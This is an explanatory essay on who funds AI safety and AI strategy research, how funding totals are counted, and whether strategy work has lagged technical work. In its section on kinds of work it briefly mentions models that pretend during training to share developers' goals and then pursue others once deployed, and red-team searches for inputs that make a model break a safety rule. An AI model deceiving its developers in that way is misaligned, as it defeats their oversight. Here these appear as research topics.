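# Funding for AI safety and AI strategy research, and why strategy work has grown slowly

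## What AI safety research and AI strategy research are, and who pays for them

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Researchers worry that people might use a capable system as a weapon, and that systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and escape their developers' control. Most of the work is technical. Researchers build AI models, test them and examine how they work internally. A smaller group does AI strategy research, which is about how governments, companies and the rest of society should handle the arrival of very capable AI. Wealthy donors, AI companies and governments fund both kinds of research, and most of the money has gone to the technical side.

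Many of the donors care most about "transformative AI". Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) defines this as software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Muehlhauser makes grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. He pointed out that even a narrow system could qualify, since the definition sets no minimum level of intelligence. For example, the United States and Russia might use such a system to automate key parts of their nuclear command, and it might set off a war by mistake.

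### The kinds of work

Technical AI safety research uses computer science and mathematics to make AI systems behave as intended and to test whether they do. A typical question is under what conditions a model will pretend, during training, to share its developers' goals so that it can pursue other goals once people are using it. Coefficient Giving's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research lists 21 areas of this sort. Several involve a contest in which a "blue team" tries to make a language model follow a safety rule with very high reliability, and a "red team" searches for unusual inputs that make the model break the rule. In other areas, researchers study the model's internal activity, for instance by training small detectors on it to catch harmful acts. An outsider with the right skills can often rerun these experiments to check the results.

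AI strategy research is the study of how humanity can best handle the transition to very capable AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides. One question is how fast the transition will happen. If AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, a handful of people at one or two companies may make the most important decisions, and legislatures will have little time to act. If the same change takes decades, ordinary institutions can adapt as it happens. No experiment can settle this question, so researchers have to argue from evidence on computing, economic growth and the history of other technologies. Often they first have to work out exactly what the question is. Macrostrategy, the most general part of the field, is the study of which large-scale developments matter most for the long-run future.

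Muehlhauser used "AI governance" to mean the local and global norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will affect what AI does to society. People also use the term for the work of studying and improving them. A governance researcher might ask whether a company should have to stop enlarging a model once it meets a preset threshold on a test of dangerous abilities, and who would check.

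Policy work turns an aim like that into text that somebody can adopt. The text might specify, for example, which accidents an AI developer must report, to which agency, and how soon. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited proposals "in enough detail that they can be debated and implemented by policymakers". Once the text is written, advocates press for its adoption, and civil servants or company staff carry it out.

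Field-building is spending on the people and institutions of a research field rather than on the research itself. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* uses the term "capacity-building", and its examples are mostly courses, fellowships, conferences, local groups and podcasts. A field-builder might ask how a software engineer can learn enough about information security to help protect the most advanced models from theft.

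These labels overlap, which makes the money harder to count. Coefficient's governance call had a heading for "technical AI governance", which covers engineering work that helps rules function, such as security standards for developers and controls on computing power. The same call had a heading for "strategic analysis and threat modeling", so it treated strategy research as part of governance. Coefficient's technical call included "conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI", much of which could fairly be called strategy, though it said applicants on that topic would face a high bar. Field-building also overlaps with the other categories, since a research institute that takes on fellows is also training them, and Open Philanthropy expected many of its grants to support both research and field-building.

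Estimates of how much funding goes to strategy research depend on how grants are classified. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the example of a three-year, $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the progress of AI. Epoch tests models, collects data and is starting programmes on the economics of AI, so analysts could reasonably file the grant under either technical work or strategy. Some counts make the sorting easier by grouping strategy, governance, policy and advocacy as "non-technical work", but then a rise in lobbying looks the same as a rise in research.

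### How money reaches a researcher

In the simplest case, a donor gives money to a grantmaker, the grantmaker picks an organisation, and the organisation pays a researcher. Coefficient Giving is the main example of such a grantmaker. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The couple give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Coefficient's staff decide which projects to recommend.

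In the governance call, applicants first filled in a short form, which Coefficient suggested should take no more than an hour, and staff aimed to answer within three weeks. Applicants who got through spent another two to six hours writing a full proposal, then waited up to three more weeks. If staff still liked the idea, one of them investigated it, questioned the applicant about the plan and settled a budget. The money might then come from Good Ventures or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists who had asked to hear about such projects. Donors other than Good Ventures have become important to Coefficient. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that they gave more than $200 million that year across all its causes. A research organisation that wins a grant spends it on salaries, computing, travel and rent.

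Many grants begin without an application. Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that would draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after their first conversation. When it closed its call for governance proposals, it said staff would spend more of their time looking for gaps and filling them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, the leader of its governance team advertised for a recruiter to find people who could start the missing projects. Grantmakers at Coefficient therefore look for people to fund as well as judging proposals. According to its recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new hire would likely direct more than $30 million in the first year.

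Other donors rely on regranting, which means giving money to another organization or person who chooses the final recipients. Manifund runs a website where donors can give money to individual "regrantors", who make grants without asking anyone's permission. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, built around the donor Jaan Tallinn, has part-time recommenders who evaluate applications and advise the donors. It also gives about 40 people a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve faster grants. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give.

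Small grants to individuals usually come through this part of the system. For years the Long-Term Future Fund was a common place to apply. In August 2026 its parent organisation announced in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* that it was closing the old fund and opening a new one for early-stage work, with grants typically between $10,000 and $150,000. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-change programme to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, along with a grant to support it. A lawyer who wants to move into work on AI risk now applies to BlueDot, and the money may pass from Good Ventures to Coefficient to BlueDot before reaching the lawyer.

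An analyst who adds up what each body gave will count a dollar more than once if it passed through several of them. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post on the site of AI Impacts, a small research group, gives the example of SAIRC, a strategy centre at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded SAIRC through the Future of Life Institute. The author tried to count such money only once but was not sure that he had managed it everywhere. Counting what recipients received is no simpler, because organisations collect from several funders at once. FAR.AI, which does technical research, named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

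### Companies and governments

AI companies pay for safety research mainly by employing researchers. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind or OpenAI draws a salary and runs experiments on the company's own models and computers. No list of grants records the cost, so outsiders have to guess. For 2016, AI Impacts assumed about $300,000 per researcher, including computing and overheads, and multiplied that by a headcount pieced together from conversations. The result can mislead as a measure of the field's growth, because several of those researchers had just left non-profit or academic jobs. A person who moves from a thinly funded charity to OpenAI may cost ten times as much afterwards, which raises spending on AI safety steeply without adding anyone to the field.

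Companies also support outside research, and Manifund records two examples. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. NVIDIA, which makes the chips that most AI developers use, committed computing worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

Governments pay for research through their own institutes and through the agencies that fund science. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million for technical research, whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and private philanthropies. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million for a year's work on understanding, controlling and testing AI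 systems.

### Why strategy research depends more on donors

Those two public programmes fund only technical research. Strategy researchers have fewer sources of funding, partly because their work yields no product. A finding that a fast transition is more likely than a slow one, for example, can't be sold. Much technical safety research, by contrast, also helps companies that sell access to language models, because they want their models to follow instructions and resist abuse.

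AI companies pay for some of this work. Muehlhauser listed several OpenAI reports among the analyses of AI's possible course that he had found helpful. But AI companies have an obvious stake in whether somebody should regulate them or slow them down, and some funders organise their finances to avoid this kind of conflict of interest. The Astralis Foundation, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, accepts nothing from governments, major AI companies or those companies' employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, and by default it gives its shares in them to a malaria charity to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest.

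Governments would be the main users of a good strategy, which gives them a reason to fill the gap. In 2020 Muehlhauser found that relatively few people who worked on AI governance shared his focus on transformative AI. He thought this was understandable because the problems were speculative, lay beyond the planning horizon of most institutions, and in some cases might be impossible to work on until later. Coefficient Giving noted in September 2026 that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. That ought to make strategy work easier for governments to fund, though it does not guarantee that they will.

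AI strategy research also fits poorly into university departments. One of Muehlhauser's example questions is whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards. Answering it requires some computer science, economics and law and a good deal of international relations, and no single department hires for that mixture. Someone who studies how language models fail, by contrast, can apply for a post in computer science. Coefficient's technical call offered start-up money for new academic laboratories, while its governance call was open to academic research but had no similar offer for new professors. In early 2017 AI Impacts could find only one large centre for AI strategy, the Future of Humanity Institute with SAIRC.

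That leaves donors, who have a precedent for funding this kind of work. As the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on who would control the Soviet arsenal. Carter and his co-authors presented it to the senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill that Carter helped to draft. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser uses this case to show how much governing a technology can achieve, and claims no closer similarity to AI. Donors to strategy research hope for this sort of result, though the foundations can't take all the credit, since the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to see them.

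In 2017 an analyst writing for AI Impacts found that AI strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, while total AI safety spending doubled. People have since disagreed about why strategy budgets grew more slowly. Some say the research questions are too complicated to give to newcomers. Others cite doubt about which policies would do good, a lack of training and jobs, or the way grantmakers choose what to fund.

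## Where the money comes from and how much there is

AI safety research got its first large donation in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks from new technology. The institute used the money for a round of research grants. It still funds research, though it is small by today's standards. According to Manifund, its eight grants in 2025 came to $7.1 million.

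Open Philanthropy started funding the field the same year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that few other philanthropists were interested and that there weren't many obvious things to pay for. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. It supported academic research, new institutes and training, and gave grantees a lot of freedom to disagree with it and with each other.

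Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety grew from about $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43 million in 2017. The 2017 jump is a poor guide to the size of the field, because $30 million of it was a single grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. By 2021, the grants had reached about $82 million a year. Nearly all of the money came from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a separate organisation that other donors could also use, rather than hire staff for their own foundation.

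Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, became the second large donor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which started in 2019. Manifund puts SFF's annual totals at $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Most of that money goes to reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The total jumped in 2026 because Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a donor and put $29 million into the main round. Tallinn gave about $34 million that year, so without Moskovitz the fund would have stayed roughly the same size.

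### The FTX collapse and the arrival of governments

In February 2022 the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched the FTX Future Fund. By August it had given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million. In all of 2022 Open Philanthropy gave the field about $73 million, SFF about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million. The Future Fund therefore supplied more than a quarter of what these four funders gave that year.

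FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 and the fund shut down. Many recipients of grants made after mid-August had to return the money in the bankruptcy process. It is unclear how much AI safety received before the shutdown, but analysts who count only grants to named recipients find $18.7 million.

Tallinn's fund gave more after the collapse, with about $13 million for AI safety in its first round of 2023. Open Philanthropy was slower. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, well below the 2021 figure, and that it had moved too slowly. He blamed the delay on trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. He also thought his organisation had failed to notice how quickly better AI models were making technical research more productive.

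Governments began funding the field during this lull. In 2023 Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research, put about $74 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) set aside $20 million over 2023 and 2024 for research on making machine-learning systems safe, $5 million of it from Open Philanthropy. Canada later put about $37 million into its own institute, and Australia put about $20 million into one.

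### How much Coefficient gives now

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to what it calls "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding" in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone.

This growth surprised Coefficient Giving too. In its March 2026 letter, it warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year because staff would be busy starting new organisations. Funding for technical safety had already more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. These sums are still small compared with the cost of building AI. Berger and Oehlsen put capital spending on AI data centres at over $200 billion in 2024, so Coefficient's $168 million for that year was less than 0.1% of it.

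Coefficient's description of the series leaves out policy. Its AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025, according to the Coefficient Giving job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. If those grants fall outside the series, Coefficient gave about $490 million to AI work in 2025, and the $351 million figure is much too low. Coefficient doesn't say whether the series includes them.

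I suspect the series includes some governance money. Technical safety took $46 million of the $168 million in 2024, which leaves $122 million. AI information security probably didn't account for much of that, since Berger wrote that nobody at the organisation had clearly been in charge of it in recent years. So either field-building took most of the rest, or the series also includes governance grants.

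Coefficient's published grants for 2025 support the same conclusion. They total $409 million across two funds, one for AI and one for catastrophic risks in general. Without the governance team's $140 million, the total is about $269 million, well short of $351 million. Berger and Oehlsen also use "AI safety and security" for work that includes national policy and proposed legislation. But unpublished grants could explain the gap, and the governance team also funds information security, which would count as "security" in any case.

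### The other funders, and how far the field depends on one

Manifund's November 2026 bulletin covers 13 funders. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and a dash means the bulletin has no figure.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Published grants for 2025. Coefficient's own series has 351 for 2025 and over 1,000 for 2026 |
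| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate. The foundation hasn't published a list of its AI grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | A staff member's post, and a 2026 target that Longview has since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | This Swiss non-profit plans to give "up to" 100, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | — | 100 | A job advertisement. Astralis publishes no totals |
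| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | The fund's own site |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of the first round of this new shared grant process |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Estimates. The fund publishes no annual totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | An announced programme for 2025, an estimate for 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants up to 1 November, extended to a full year |
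| GTR AI Safety Fund | — | 10 | A German investor's pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Its own records, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (before August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund) | 1 | 4 | Public grants database for 2025, an estimate for 2026 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the listed total in 2025 and about 54% of what the funders expect to give in 2026. The 2025 share changes little when Coefficient's giving is counted differently. It is 69% using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million, 67% counting only the published grants from its AI fund, and 76% adding the governance team's $140 million to the $351 million.

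I put less weight on the fall in Coefficient's share to 54%, because it depends heavily on the figures for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, and neither has published grants that would confirm them. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62%. If Longview also gave no more than it did in 2025, the share would be 68%, not far below the previous year's.

The table counts some money more than once. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, so that money appears in both rows. The identifiable overlaps come to less than $20 million for 2026, or about 1% of the total.

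Money for other causes is harder to subtract from the totals because Coefficient and Longview don't publish a breakdown. Coefficient's 2025 figure includes $85 million from its fund for catastrophic risks in general. Longview also advises donors on nuclear weapons policy, and its $200 million was a target for the money it hopes to direct. The totals are therefore best read as upper estimates of what the listed funders give to AI safety.

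The table also makes the donors look more varied than they are. Moskovitz supplied 46% of the money in SFF's main 2026 round, and he was expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can apply to SFF, where different people judge applications, but nearly half of the money there also comes from Moskovitz. If he and Tuna gave less, several funders would have less to spend at the same time.

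Coefficient has been looking for other donors. They supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024, according to Berger. Their share rose to roughly a fifth in 2025. Those figures cover all of Coefficient's causes, including global health, and Coefficient doesn't say how much of the outside money went to AI.

### The OpenAI Foundation and spending inside AI companies

The OpenAI Foundation is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", according to Manifund, but by 1 November it still hadn't named the recipients. The foundation uses the term to cover defences against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people, as well as the safety of AI models, so grants to make AI systems behave as intended may be a small part of the total.

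Across all causes, the foundation had announced seven commitments worth $815 million by late September and paid out nearly $200 million. Its goal is $1 billion in a year, but it counts grant agreements towards that goal when it approves them and may pay out the cash much later.

AI companies have given away much less through the Frontier Model Forum's $10 million fund. The fund's backers were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with philanthropists including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. In one round, 11 of more than 100 proposals received a little over $5 million in total. The Forum is keeping the remaining money for narrowly defined projects.

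Companies probably spend far more on their own safety researchers. DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company called Conjecture spent an estimated $32 million or so on them in 2023, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This rough estimate is based on salaries and assumed team sizes of 5 to 40 people.

That estimate is now badly out of date. Coefficient Giving says it competes for staff with big AI companies, where people working on safety could earn millions of dollars a year. If 200 such researchers each cost their employers $2 million a year, the total would be $400 million, more than Coefficient committed in 2025. The headcount and the cost per researcher are made up for illustration, but company spending could easily exceed what any funder in the table other than Coefficient gives. Coefficient's 72% is its share of listed grant funding, so its share of all spending on AI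 safety must be lower.

### Why totals disagree

Some totals count money when a funder promises it and others when a researcher spends it, which can make a large difference to the total for a single year. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to CHAI, an AI safety centre at Berkeley. A list of grants would count all of that in 2021, while the centre's budgets would show about $2 million a year. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, the guest post on the AI Impacts site, estimated the field's spending for 2017 at about $9 million, while Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI that year was more than three times as large.

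Some promised money never arrives. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that this funding seems not to have happened, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

Many grants are also missing from public records. Berger said in 2025 that Coefficient's database generally leaves out money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's Good Ventures. Other grants appear late or never. In mid-October 2026, the published total for the two funds in the table was $287 million for the year so far, less than Coefficient says it committed in August. Published figures for past years also change. The 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks, apparently because Coefficient changed the dates or categories of some grants.

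People also draw the boundaries of AI safety differently. For 2024 it is possible to find four figures for Coefficient's giving:

- about $28 million, from a count that relied on published grants for technical safety
- $46 million for technical safety, from Coefficient's letter of March 2026
- roughly $50 million for technical safety research, from Berger's review a year earlier
- $168 million, from the series that adds security and field-building

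The figure "about $1 billion in 2026" has referred to several different totals. In its job advertisement, Coefficient Giving said it expected to direct that much to AI and biosecurity combined. In May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* gave roughly the same figure for AI grants from Good Ventures alone, with additional money coming from other donors. By September, Coefficient expected to direct over $1 billion to AI and listed another $150 million separately for biosecurity. Anyone comparing these statements could mistake a change of definition for growth.

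The same problem will probably affect policy spending. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* advertises jobs on a new U.S. AI policy team, where each grantmaker is expected to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. Once the new team is running, the older governance team's total may no longer cover all of Coefficient's policy grants.

Private investors have put about $268 million into five start-ups that sell AI security or tools for understanding models. Some of that money pays for useful research, but the investors expect a profit, and much of the work is ordinary product development. Adding it to grants would make the field look considerably richer but wouldn't help a researcher find funding to apply for.

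### Whether governments overtook philanthropy

Some people who have counted these grants conclude that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Their count covers about $764 million in grants since 2005, including roughly $340 million from governments, nearly all of it since 2023, and $177 million from Open Philanthropy.

I think the claim is wrong for the years since 2023, because the count behind it leaves out most of the philanthropic money. Its total for 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million from all funders, including governments. Coefficient alone committed $519 million over 2024 and 2025, $351 million of it in 2025. Manifund's own database, Trace, tracks $3.5 billion in AI safety funding since 2007, more than four times the count's overall total.

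The claim may be true of 2023 alone. Britain's £100 million was worth about $125 million, while SFF gave $33 million that year, FTX had collapsed, and Open Philanthropy hadn't yet expanded its technical grants. But Britain's money was meant to set up and run a public body over more than a year, so it isn't directly comparable to a year of research grants.

Some of the money counted as government funding is private, such as the quarter of the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy funded. The count also probably misses government spending on staff and running costs, which rarely appears as a grant, so the true government total is probably higher. It would have to be much higher to exceed what Coefficient, SFF and other philanthropic funders spent in 2025, because the government programmes listed here add up to far less.

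### The donors who may come next

Funders expect much more money if Anthropic and OpenAI go public, because many of their shareholders plan to give away some of their wealth. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the two listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give about $37 billion annually across all causes. Five percent of that annual amount would roughly equal what all 13 funders in the table expect to give in 2026.

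Luke Muehlhauser expects a large share to go to AI. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. His figure includes investments as well as grants, and he was writing to recruit staff to help spend the money. When Smith asked how large Coefficient might become, Berger said he had "basically no idea", because the potential donors are individuals who will decide for themselves.

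Coefficient Giving is nevertheless preparing for the money. It argues that a grant today is worth more to organisations than the same grant in two years, because they need time to hire and make plans. It wants them to be big enough to use new funds well when they arrive. But organisations may expand and then not receive the money. Much of this expected wealth is in the shares of two AI companies, so a fall in the share prices would shrink many donors' budgets at the same time.

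## Whether strategy work has grown more slowly than technical work

The claim that AI strategy has lagged goes back to a post by Sebastian Farquhar on the Center for Effective Altruism's blog, which AI Impacts republished in February 2017. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, the risk that AI far more capable than people would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The total was about $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and he forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Strategy budgets grew by about 20% in 2016, while the total doubled.

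If strategy spending grows by 20% while total spending doubles, strategy's share of the total falls to 60% of what it was. In 2014, two organisations did almost all the work on AI safety and strategy, and strategy was about half of it. The Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford mostly did macrostrategy, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did technical research. Most of the growth in 2015 came from MIRI and from companies. If strategy spending stayed at about $0.9 million that year, it would have been 27% of the total. If it then grew by 20% in 2016 while the total doubled, it would have reached about $1.05 million, or 16% of the total.

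### How much weight the 2017 estimate can bear

Farquhar tried to count money in the year researchers spent it. This was hardest for the grants the Future of Life Institute made with Elon Musk's donation. He assumed that every recipient spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its grant in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, because universities take months to release money. He took these percentages from the grants as a group, so they will be wrong for many projects.

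The grants mainly expanded small technical projects, and none of their spending falls in 2015. This schedule produces a jump in technical spending in 2016 that reflects the timing of one large gift more than a steady trend. The grants were due to run out by 2018, and Farquhar warned that a "funding cliff" might follow.

His figures for companies depend on very few people. At the end of 2016, he thought Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. At his assumed $300,000 per researcher, employing all three teams for a full year would cost between $1.2 million and $2.1 million. Most of DeepMind's safety researchers had only just joined, so most of their cost belongs to 2017.

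With numbers this small, a few hires could have changed the result. In the illustration above, strategy's 20% growth is about $175,000, less than the assumed cost of one company researcher. Three more strategy researchers at that cost would have brought strategy's growth roughly level with the whole field's.

Budgets also undercount work done for little or no pay. A team on the global politics of AI was forming at Yale, and Farquhar noted that such groups mostly had low salaries or none. His total counts a month's work at DeepMind as $25,000 but a month's work by an unpaid member of the Yale team as nothing. The number of people working on strategy could therefore have been growing faster than the funding for it.

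The most important limit of Farquhar's estimate is that it leaves out both near-term AI policy and computer scientists working on related problems, such as how to verify or audit software. He had noticed many people from outside the AI safety community moving into near-term policy, but he didn't count them. His estimate describes a small community of people who worried about superintelligence, so it can't show whether policy work in general was lagging.

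The MIT Media Lab had just announced a $27 million centre whose exact plans were still unclear. That was more than four times what the whole field, as Farquhar counted it, spent in 2016. If the centre had turned out to work on AI policy and he had included it, non-technical work would have appeared to be growing faster than technical work.

Farquhar also said that "non-technical funding" as a whole had not kept up, which he attributed to a less clearly defined route into the work. His 20% figure is for strategy, however. Outreach, ethics research and rationality training, which are also non-technical, had all appeared in the community since 2014, so they were growing from almost nothing. The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, spent $920,000 in 2015, about as much as all of strategy in the illustration.

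That centre may also partly explain why some later summaries give the 2017 forecast as about $9 million instead of $10.5 million. Farquhar had no budget figure for it and assumed $1 million, but only in his breakdown of spending by type. He called the 2017 figures a very loose guess.

His evidence supports the claim that strategy budgets in this community grew more slowly than technical ones in 2016, but it covers only that year and very little money. Finding out whether the pattern lasted would require budget figures from later years.

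### Counting people instead of money

Counting staff avoids the problem of salaries, because a researcher counts the same whether a charity or a technology company pays them. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), Stephen McAleese listed organisations that worked to reduce existential risk from AI and estimated how many full-time equivalent researchers each had, counting two half-time researchers as one. He used staff pages where he could, asked people who worked at the organisations, and otherwise relied on LinkedIn or the names on published work. His estimates added up to 277 technical and 86 non-technical researchers, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

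The non-technical estimate was less reliable. McAleese gave a range of 41 to 203 and said he had put more work into the technical side. He defined non-technical research as governance, policy and "meta-level" work such as his own post. One reader argued that the true figure was nearer 55, partly because the list credited ten safety researchers to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank on technology and national security. The reader had heard that CSET had well under ten. McAleese lowered several other entries after such comments, but not CSET's.

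A September 2025 update estimated that the field had about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. Over three years, technical work had doubled (about 26% a year) and non-technical work had grown fivefold (about 71% a year). The non-technical workforce was a third the size of the technical one in 2022 and five-sixths its size by 2025. On these numbers, Farquhar's worry about non-technical work was out of date.

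The same update can also give the opposite impression. It charts staff numbers for every year from 2010 to 2025 and shows the curve that best fits each series. Technical staff numbers grew exponentially, by about 21% a year. Non-technical staff numbers were closer to a straight line, rising by about the same number of people each year, so their percentage growth shrank as the total got larger. One reader of the charts concluded that governance was growing more slowly than technical safety, even over the last three years.

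Part of the explanation is the length of the period. A straight line can fit fifteen years of data fairly well even if the last few points rise above it, and the update notes that non-technical growth sped up around 2023. The 71% figure uses only 2022 and 2025, so it covers the fast years and leaves out the slow ones before them.

The bigger problem is that the update uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it began, instead of measuring the earlier years. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that started in 2018, had 40 people on the 2025 list, so the chart shows 40 people in 2018. McAleese's 2022 list gave it ten. The chart also shows 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from its founding in 2010, although Farquhar found only three or four there at the end of 2016. This method can't show an organisation growing, so all growth on the chart comes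 from new organisations.

Applying the rule to the 2025 lists gives 294 people in non-technical work in 2022, more than three times the number McAleese counted at the time. This lowers the growth rate since then from 71% a year to about 18%. For technical work, the rule gives about 400 people in 2022 and growth of 15% to 17% a year, depending on how one corrects a double entry for Apart Research, a group that runs research events. Non-technical work still grew slightly faster by this measure.

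Neither pair of growth rates is right. The chart hides real growth inside organisations, while comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals exaggerates growth because the later list is more complete. The 2025 list has 489 non-technical FTEs before rounding:

- 166 work at the twelve organisations that were also on the 2022 list, where they had 76 people between them
- 195 work at organisations that have started, or moved into non-technical work, since 2022
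- 128 work at organisations that already existed by 2022 but that the earlier list doesn't name

The last group includes The Future Society, an advocacy organisation with 18 people, and two institutes that study AI's effects on society, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 each. These three organisations could account for almost a third of the apparent increase since 2022. Without them, non-technical growth is about 61% a year. The technical list gained older organisations too, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20 people, so the estimate of technical growth is also somewhat too high.

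The kind of work on the non-technical list also changed. McAleese counted researchers in 2022, but the 2025 list also includes the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law, with 50 people, and the protest group PauseAI, with 20. Organisations it labels as advocacy have 79 people in total. MIRI, the largest technical group in Farquhar's time, now appears on both lists. The technical list says it closed in 2024, and the non-technical list says it started as an advocacy group that year.

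Readers of the update raised further objections. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff worked on questions relevant to governing transformative AI. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, where the list had ten. The same reader pointed out that the list left out many Chinese groups and a lot of AI safety work at universities and other organisations that don't use the label. The update's author had found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and made what he called an intuitive guess at each number.

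The most serious gap in the 2025 list is probably at the AI companies. It lists 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, where McAleese had listed 20 three years earlier. One reader thought DeepMind's team had passed 40. If companies hired many more safety researchers than the list shows, technical work grew faster than 26% a year, and the ratio of five to six makes technical and strategy work look more equal than they are.

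Researchers can add topic labels to their profiles on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work. About 45 people had chosen "AI governance" in 2022, and more than 300 had by 2025. This sign of growth doesn't depend on anyone's list of organisations. Some of these people surely did the same work before they adopted the label, but a sevenfold rise is hard to explain by relabelling alone.

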